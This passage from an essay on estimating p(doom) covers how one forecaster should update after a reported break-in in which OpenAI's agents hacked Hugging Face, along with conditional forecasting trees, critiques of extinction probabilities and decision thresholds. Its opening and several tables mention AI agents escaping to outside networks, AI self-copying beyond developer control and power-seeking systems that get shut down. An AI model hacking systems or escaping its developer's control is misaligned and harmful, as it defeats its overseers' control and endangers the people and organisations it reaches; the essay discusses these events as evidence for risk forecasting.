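Marta heard about the break-in repeatedly. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) published a statement on 21 July and an update on 29 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a talk about it on 5 August and published a 37-page report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis.

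Suppose she had multiplied her odds by 1.5 after the disclosure, the first statement, the talk and each of the two long reports. Her probability of AI control would have reached 65%, and extinction 27%, even though all five updates came from the same break-in. The mistake is easy to make over several weeks because each report feels like a new reason to worry.

A new report can still matter if it changes her understanding of what happened, but she should then replace the old ratio rather than apply a second one. If the August reports persuade her that the ratio should have been 2, she should go back to her original 20% and multiply the odds by 2, which gives 33.3%. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents and that journalists accepted the industry's dramatic story. If that argument persuades her instead, she might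 go back to 20% and use a ratio of 1.1.

Separate incidents do count as further evidence. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their own models had reached outside networks during tests. But after one company's agents have escaped, similar incidents elsewhere are less surprising whether or not the forecast outcome will happen, so their ratios should be closer to 1. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents. If Marta had read about those before she chose her 20%, that number already included some of this evidence.

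The amount of coverage is a poor guide to the likelihood ratio. Gwern argues in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* that reading more news can leave people understanding the world less well, because the media select striking stories rather than typical ones. Strong feelings can mislead in the same way. One forum post is titled *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, and many people probably felt the same that summer. That feeling may be a good reason to look at the evidence again, but it shouldn't get its own likelihood ratio.

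### Choosing in advance what would change her mind

Marta can decide in advance how she would respond to particular events. Otherwise, she may be tempted afterwards to pick whichever ratio supports what she already thinks.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe how the Forecasting Research Institute looked for events worth forecasting. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would substantially change that probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with clear rules for settling the answers. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction, answered every question quickly, then spent longer on a shortlist. The researchers also gave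 parts of the shortlist to 11 experts who were worried about extinction.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, meaning how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. An event that would change it enormously scores poorly if it will almost certainly never happen. Let p be someone's current probability of extinction and q their probability after learning an answer. The researchers measured the size of the change with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

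D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Dividing it by the value of learning outright whether extinction will happen, −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), gives the share of a person's uncertainty that the question should resolve.

One superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, but said they would raise it to 10% if, by 2030, AI systems were preventing large numbers of people from accessing their money, voting or using the internet. The forecaster gave that event only a 0.5% chance, but the question still scored 25%, because half of the 0.1% extinction probability came from cases where the event happened (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%).

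| Event | Superforecasters' average score | Worried experts' average score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the world's response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from money, voting, free movement, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
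| By 2070, AI investment is high, experts find alignment very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters mostly looked for actual harm, while the experts cared more about whether researchers had solved alignment. The last event made the experts more worried but slightly reassured the superforecasters, possibly because they thought that if no AI of that kind was aligned in 2070, then probably none existed.

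The ranking is only suggestive. No more than eight people in either group scored any question, and the person who gave 25% accounts for most of the superforecasters' 3.6%. Even the best questions would remove only a small part of the uncertainty. By the same formula, learning whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would happen would remove about 2.6% of Marta's uncertainty about AI control. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites.

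The break-in comes close to the third event in the table, since OpenAI said afterwards that it had deactivated the research model involved. Before the break-in, the superforecasters said on average that such an event would multiply their probability of extinction by 2.4, and the experts said 1.4. Marta's probability rose by a factor of 1.3, from 9.6% to 12.4%, so by that standard she hasn't overreacted. It makes sense that the superforecasters, who were more sceptical, gave a higher factor, because people who already expect an event learn less from it.

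Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to public forecasts, so readers can try the method themselves. Marta writes three questions of her own, two of which would reassure her. These figures are also only illustrations.

| Event by the end of 2030 | Chance it happens | AI control if it does | AI control if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI copies itself outside its developer's control and survives for a month | 30% | 40% | 22% |
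| Independent researchers can reliably detect hidden goals in the most capable AI systems | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| The US and China agree to limit AI development and can check that both comply | 15% | 17% | 29% |

In each row, the last two figures, weighted by how likely each answer is, have to average about 27%, her current probability. In the first row, for example, 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 22% is 27.4%. McCaslin and colleagues ran a similar check in their survey and asked people to revise answers that failed it. If two of her events happen, Marta can't simply apply both changes, because they may overlap. The researchers therefore asked superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four important events. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times its current level if all four happened and 0.3 times if none did.

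Marta dates her forecast, attaches the table of events and writes:

"If someone builds advanced AI before 2100, I give extinction by the end of that year a 12% chance, lasting catastrophe 19%, a mixed outcome 26% and a good outcome 43%. I think there is a 15% chance that nobody builds it, which lowers the figures to 11%, 16%, 22% and 36%. All of them take account of whatever people do to make AI safe. I am least certain about whether AI takes lasting control, which I put at 27%, and whether it would then kill everyone, which I put at 40%."

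## Whether the evidence supports a number, and what the number is for

Marta can explain how she reached 12%, but neither she nor anyone else who forecasts extinction can show that their method gives the right answer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should therefore not rely on such numbers. They republished the essay in autumn 2026, when p(doom) was front-page news.

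### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think people often don't ask for the evidence behind p(doom) because they assume that a number must come from a calculation. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking what it was based on. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind someone quoting odds on the Kentucky Derby without giving reasons, since listeners can ignore the odds. But they hold that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it owes them an explanation.

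They see three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right, and think all of them fail for extinction from AI.

| Basis for the estimate | Where it works | Why they think it fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Car insurance | Nothing similar enough has happened |
| Theory | Asteroid impacts | No theory covers technical progress and loss of control |
| Judgement | Elections and other political events | Forecasters disagree enormously, and nobody can check which of them are skilled |

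They accept that choosing past cases for comparison always takes some judgement, but think extinction from AI is much further from any precedent than a car accident or a country leaving the euro. Freitas-Groff's reference classes support their view, since those classes produced probabilities ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Theory works for estimating asteroid risk because the system is purely physical. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to guess how much computing power a human-level system needs by comparing it with the brain, but that guess doesn't help predict whether people could control such a system.

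The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't distinguish from zero on the organisers' graph. These estimates differ by at least a factor of 100. The participants' written reasons, which included a scenario where AI accidentally wiped out humanity by cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold, didn't help to close the gap.

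A track record can't easily show who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows an event's true probability and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. If they forecast different events, with probabilities across the whole range, they would need about a hundred million forecasts each before the first was 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, they would need about a trillion.

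Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks. The two forecasters disagree only about events with probabilities below 1%, so the other 99% of their forecasts add noise. If both forecast the same events, all with probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,000 events would be enough to detect the habit under either rule. But nobody has a record of 1,000 rare events that resemble extinction from AI.

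Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people often go into AI research believing AI can change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Their essay leaves out most reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for making laws, but it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low. At least one known error would tend to make them too low, since superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

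Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies that make sense only if the risk is high, notably restrictions on AI development, and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. In a new preface (2026), they say they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They think putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They are warning policymakers, who may assume that a p(doom) comes from a tested method, as most official forecasts do.

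### What this means for governments and for individuals

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. Like Kent, Alexander finds words too vague, since "very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then, even though the second is less likely.

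Alexander also argues that a good forecasting team's probabilities help people make better decisions. If the team gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader who relies on that number will do better, over many such forecasts, than one who picks numbers at random. Alexander sees no reason to deny that a number this useful is the chance of the event. He admits that probabilities about AI are more "lightly held" than those about impeachment, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

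Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about the principle. They dispute whether anyone's number for extinction has the useful properties of the 17% for impeachment. We know the impeachment forecasters are good because we can check many of their earlier forecasts against what happened. Alexander's argument therefore shows that it makes sense to state a probability of extinction, but gives us no reason to trust a particular one.

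The demand for public justification applies only to governments. Marta doesn't need anyone's agreement to decide how to spend her savings or whom to vote for, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. But unreliable forecasts are as much a problem for her as for a minister. If her figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, she needs to know which of her decisions an error that large would change.

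The argument also proves less about what governments should do than Narayanan and Kapoor want. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why they shouldn't also have to help if it is high. A government that leaves AI unrestricted may be exposing people to a danger they could reasonably refuse to accept, so it too owes them an explanation.

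Governments can't always wait for a tested method, and leaving out the number may only hide the judgement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes how President Kennedy asked his military chiefs in 1961 about a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote that it had "a fair chance of success", which Kennedy took to mean that the odds were favourable.

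In Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They thought this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. The number revealed a mismatch that nobody would have noticed if she had given only the label.

### How much evidence is behind the number

Two people can both give a probability of 10% but have very different amounts of evidence for it. Suppose one engineer has seen 100 failures in 1,000 tests of a pump, and another has seen one failure in 10 tests of a different pump. Both put the chance that the next test fails at about 10%. If both pumps then fail, the first pump's failure rate rises to 101 in 1,001, still about 10%, while the second's rises to 2 in 11, or 18%. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this a difference in the weight of the evidence.

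A probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Alexander gives a 50% chance of heads both to a fair coin and to a coin he knows is biased in a direction he doesn't know. He thinks this is fine, because anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask. People can do that in conversation, but not when they read "10%" in a headline.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that confidence in a probability depends on how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think the evidence behind forecasts of extinction from AI is poor and that reasonable people disagree widely about them. New information could probably change these forecasts a lot too. Moving from 10% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood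 ratio of only 2.25, and one serious incident might provide that.

If someone has to decide now and can't learn any more, a 10% risk leads to the same choice whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. The weight of evidence matters when they can wait. Suppose a safety measure costs 5 units and would prevent a disaster that costs 100. At a 10% risk, it saves 10 units on average, for a net gain of 5. If further research wouldn't change the 10%, there is no point in doing it. But suppose the 10% stands for an even chance that the risk is really 1% or really 19%. Someone who found out which before deciding would skip the measure at 1% and gain nothing, or pay for it at 19% and gain 14, for an average gain of 7. Finding out is therefore worth up to 2 units, as long as the disaster doesn't strike in the meantime.

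Marta can tell people how fragile her number is by naming an event that would change it. If an AI copied itself outside its developer's control and survived for a month, her probability of AI control would rise to 40%, and her probability of extinction would rise from 12% to about 17%.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers think that weak evidence calls for a range of probabilities, which they call an imprecise probability. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54%, seems arbitrary, and a much cleverer person with the same evidence couldn't justify one either. A range such as 10% to 80% may seem more reasonable.

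Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* discusses a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg that also seems to favour ranges. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are yellow or black in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on yellow, as if they thought red more likely. But they would also rather bet on "yellow or black" than on "red or black", as if they thought yellow more likely. No single probability for yellow can explain both preferences, which seem to come from wanting bets with known odds.

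Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, objects that probability ranges allow foolish choices. He imagines offering someone two bets on any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other, and telling them in advance that both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

| Probability of the claim | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B | Gain from taking both |
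|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

Suppose someone is offered two bets on whether an event will happen. Bet A wins $15 if it doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and bet B wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. If she has a single probability for the event, she will accept at least one bet, because A is attractive below 60% and B is attractive above 40%. If her probability is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. Many of the rules philosophers have proposed for using ranges would let her refuse both bets, although taking both guarantees her $5.

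If she uses the midpoint of her range, 45%, she should pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and that cutoff is as arbitrary as the exact probability she wanted to avoid. In a later correction, Elga notes that the philosopher Sarah Moss found another fault with this rule. Someone who follows it can still bet in ways that no single probability would allow.

Chandler replies that Elga considers each bet separately, although the person knows that both are coming. She could compare whole plans by their worst expected result. At worst, taking only A has an expected loss of $5, and taking only B has an expected loss of $7.50. Refusing both gains nothing and taking both gains $5, so she takes both and keeps her range of probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that people with imprecise probabilities can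 make reasonable sequences of choices, and that Elga assumes too much.

The replies justify some ways of using ranges, but not picking whichever end suits the occasion. Suppose a minister puts the risk from AI at between 1% and 30%. Safety research is worth funding if the risk is above 5%, and a powerful new medical AI is worth approving if the risk is below 10%. She refuses to fund the research because the risk may be only 1%, then refuses to approve the medical AI because the risk may be 30%. No single estimate could justify both refusals, since the first requires a risk of 5% or less and the second requires a risk of 10% or more.

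Very wide ranges can also make it hard to prefer any option. Some people argue that our uncertainty about the distant future is so deep that we have no impartial reason to choose one action over another. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post from July 2026 named after Elga's paper, uses his argument to reject that conclusion.

### How much precision helps

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters lose by being vague. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, rounded each one to the middle of a category, and scored it again. With three categories, for example, 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. If rounding worsened a group's average Brier score on a question from 0.160 to 0.200, they counted that as a 25% loss.

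| Rounded to | Median loss, all forecasters | Median loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven equal categories | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three, like "low", "medium" and "high" confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two, like "unlikely" and "likely" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their error scores were very low, so a small added error could double them. Vague language would still have wasted much of their skill. Training and teamwork helped people use finer distinctions, while education and skill with numbers made little difference once Friedman and colleagues allowed for overall accuracy.

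By a deliberately conservative test, the average superforecaster could reliably use only about 11 probability categories, each about nine percentage points wide. Alexander cites research in which a superforecaster's 23% was more accurate than 20%, but this test doesn't support such a fine distinction because both figures fall into the same category.

The study is weaker evidence about extinction forecasts. Its forecasts looked an average of 76 days ahead, and Friedman and colleagues warn that their results don't support conclusions about forecasts over several years. All the questions also resolved, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Rounding to seven categories turns both 0.1% and 10% into about 7%, so most of the argument about p(doom) is over numbers within a single category.

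When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below 14% to 7%, superforecasters' scores got much worse. For forecasters as a whole, rounding gave mixed results under the Brier score but improved the median logarithmic score by 7.5%, so many people who gave very low probabilities would have had better logarithmic scores if they had said 7%. This is a reason not to put much trust in the difference between 0.5% and 2% when the person has no record of forecasting rare events. It doesn't mean that everyone should raise their p(doom) to 7%, because the questions were about ordinary politics.

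### Objections from people who worry about AI

Some critics of p(doom) think AI is extremely dangerous. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky says he spent two decades telling people to stop exchanging guesses at parties about when advanced AI would arrive. He says they started exchanging p(doom) estimates instead, just as they seemed to be listening.

He wants probabilities that depend on what people do, and points out that two people can give the same number for very different reasons. He also thinks most people lack the training to give a meaningful number, and that turning an intuition into a number may damage it. He says that in practice p(doom) works like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

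Readers of Yudkowsky's question asked whose policy he meant, and whether preventing extinction meant lowering the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. One reader thought it reasonable to ask for the probability of an AI takeover, and said that choosing what to work on required estimates of how much each action would help. Forecasters can easily meet Yudkowsky's demand for conditions by giving two probabilities, as Christiano did for takeover with and without efforts to prevent it. Yudkowsky's worry about damaged intuitions is harder to assess, because he offers no evidence for it.

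Isaac King's objection in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post he labels "complete speculation", is mostly about persuasion. Many people find it strange to put a probability on an event that has never happened, and strange to think that AI might kill everyone. He thinks hearing both ideas together makes them reject both. Campaigners on climate change and nuclear war used probabilities in academic work but didn't build their public case around them. King suggests getting people used to probabilities with harmless examples, such as a 60% chance of going to a party, and telling general audiences that AI is risky without giving a number.

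King also complains, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, that a high p(doom) has become a way to show loyalty to a group. This is plausible, but they offer impressions rather than measurements. A simple test would be to compare the numbers people give in public and in private.

There is much better evidence for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel in front of people and then asking what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question. A published p(doom) looks more relevant than a wheel, so it could easily have a stronger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the tournament's medians to anchor later forecasters,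 which would make estimates converge even if nobody had learned anything new.

A single figure may also encourage fatalism, by making extinction sound like something people can't prevent. Or it may encourage complacency, if people see a low p(doom) and stop doing the work it depends on. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers gave the example of cancelling a mission to deflect an asteroid because everyone is sure it will succeed. How often p(doom) has either effect is an open question, but giving separate figures for action and inaction should reduce both.

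Even an accurate number can distract people from a more important question. Harford retells a story about planners at a large computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in the company's mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. He wonders whether exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one.

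### Finding the disagreement

How useful a p(doom) is depends on what people ask after hearing it. A reader of King's post imagines Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Alice counts any future in which humanity loses power, while Bob counts only those in which everyone dies. Bob thinks there is a 95% chance that humanity will lose power, but he accepts this in exchange for advanced AI. Their disagreement is over whether advanced AI is worth that loss, which evidence about AI's abilities wouldn't settle.

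Agreement on a probability of doom can also mislead, because the same number can refer to different outcomes. *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people who give the same number. One expects AI to take people apart for their atoms, and the other expects humans to lose control slowly while living very good lives. Preventing these outcomes would probably require different policies.

Alice and Bob could find their disagreement in a few minutes by defining the outcome and the deadline, then giving a probability for each step. If they had just called themselves "worried" and "relaxed", they might never have asked where they disagreed. A surprising number is especially useful for this because it gives the other person something specific to question.

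Writing a number down also makes it easier to notice a change of mind. Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% within about a year. If he had called the risk "serious" both times, his readers wouldn't have known to ask what had changed, and he might have missed the change himself. But people can anchor on their old numbers, so Marta should occasionally make a fresh estimate before looking at the last one.

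### Decisions that depend on the number

Suppose Marta has $1,000 to spend now or save for retirement. She thinks the savings would grow enough to be worth $1,500 to her then, if they are worth anything. Let p be the probability that they never do her any good. She should save if

(1 − p) × $1,500 > $1,000

which is true when p is below about 33%. This p isn't her p(doom). It includes extinction before she retires, but it also includes a future so rich that nobody needs savings, and it leaves out extinction in 2090.

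Now suppose she is deciding whether to support a law that requires independent tests of new AI systems. She thinks it would remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction, and that its drawbacks would be as bad as adding 0.05 percentage points to that risk. The law is worth supporting if the risk is above 5%, because a hundredth of 5% is 0.05 percentage points.

| Relevant probability | Value of saving $1,000 | Savings decision | Risk removed by the law | Decision on the law |
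|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,485 | Save | 0.01 points | Oppose |
| 10% | $1,350 | Save | 0.1 points | Support |
| 50% | $750 | Spend | 0.5 points | Support |
| 90% | $150 | Spend | 0.9 points | Support |

Arguing about whether extinction is 10% or 90% likely would not help Marta decide on the law. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* similarly holds that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough reason to seek a pause in AI development, and that larger differences in p(doom) rarely affect what people should do.

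The 5% threshold for a pause depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk of extinction and how much harm it would do. Suppose it would do as much harm as adding 2 percentage points to that risk, perhaps by delaying cures for many diseases. The threshold would be 4% (2/0.5) if the pause removed half the risk, and 20% if it removed a tenth. Marta's 12% lies between the two, so she would need to think harder about how much of the risk a pause would remove than about whether her 12% should be 15%.

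Someone with a 90% p(doom) might also oppose the testing law, because she thinks the danger is too great for tests to reduce. In the table, though, the law removes the same share of the risk at every p(doom). People who give very different probabilities often disagree about what would help, and their views on that may matter more than their probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are justified even if p(doom) is close to zero, so governments can adopt them without agreeing on a number. But if a policy has serious drawbacks and is justified only at a higher p(doom), governments have to judge whether the risk is that high, even if they refuse to write a number down.

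### Eight million expected lives

Gowers calculates that mathematicians would save over eight million lives in expectation if they cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the money for the new institute could otherwise save 20,000 lives for certain. The institute would save more lives on average if it cut the probability of extinction by more than 20,000 in 8 billion, or 1 in 400,000. Gowers's figure of 0.1 percentage points could therefore be almost 400 times too high, and the institute would still save more lives on average.

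But the same calculation makes almost anything look worthwhile. If a petition cut the probability of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 expected lives, and nobody could show that it didn't have that effect. If the calculation also includes 100 trillion people who haven't been born, a cut of one in a billion would save 100,000 expected lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. A 10% risk of extinction isn't tiny, so the comparison doesn't show that people should ignore it. But one person's effect on that risk usually is tiny, and the calculation multiplies that effect by billions of lives or more.

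For this sum, Gowers also assumes that the institute would reduce the risk. A better mathematical understanding of AI might instead help companies build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose the work has a 55% chance of lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit falls from eight million lives to 800,000. If the chances are reversed, the expected result is a loss of 800,000 lives.

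The result is the same whether the risk of extinction starts at 10% or 60%, because the calculation uses only the change in risk. For this decision, Gowers would learn more by asking how AI companies might use the institute's work than by trying to settle on a p(doom).
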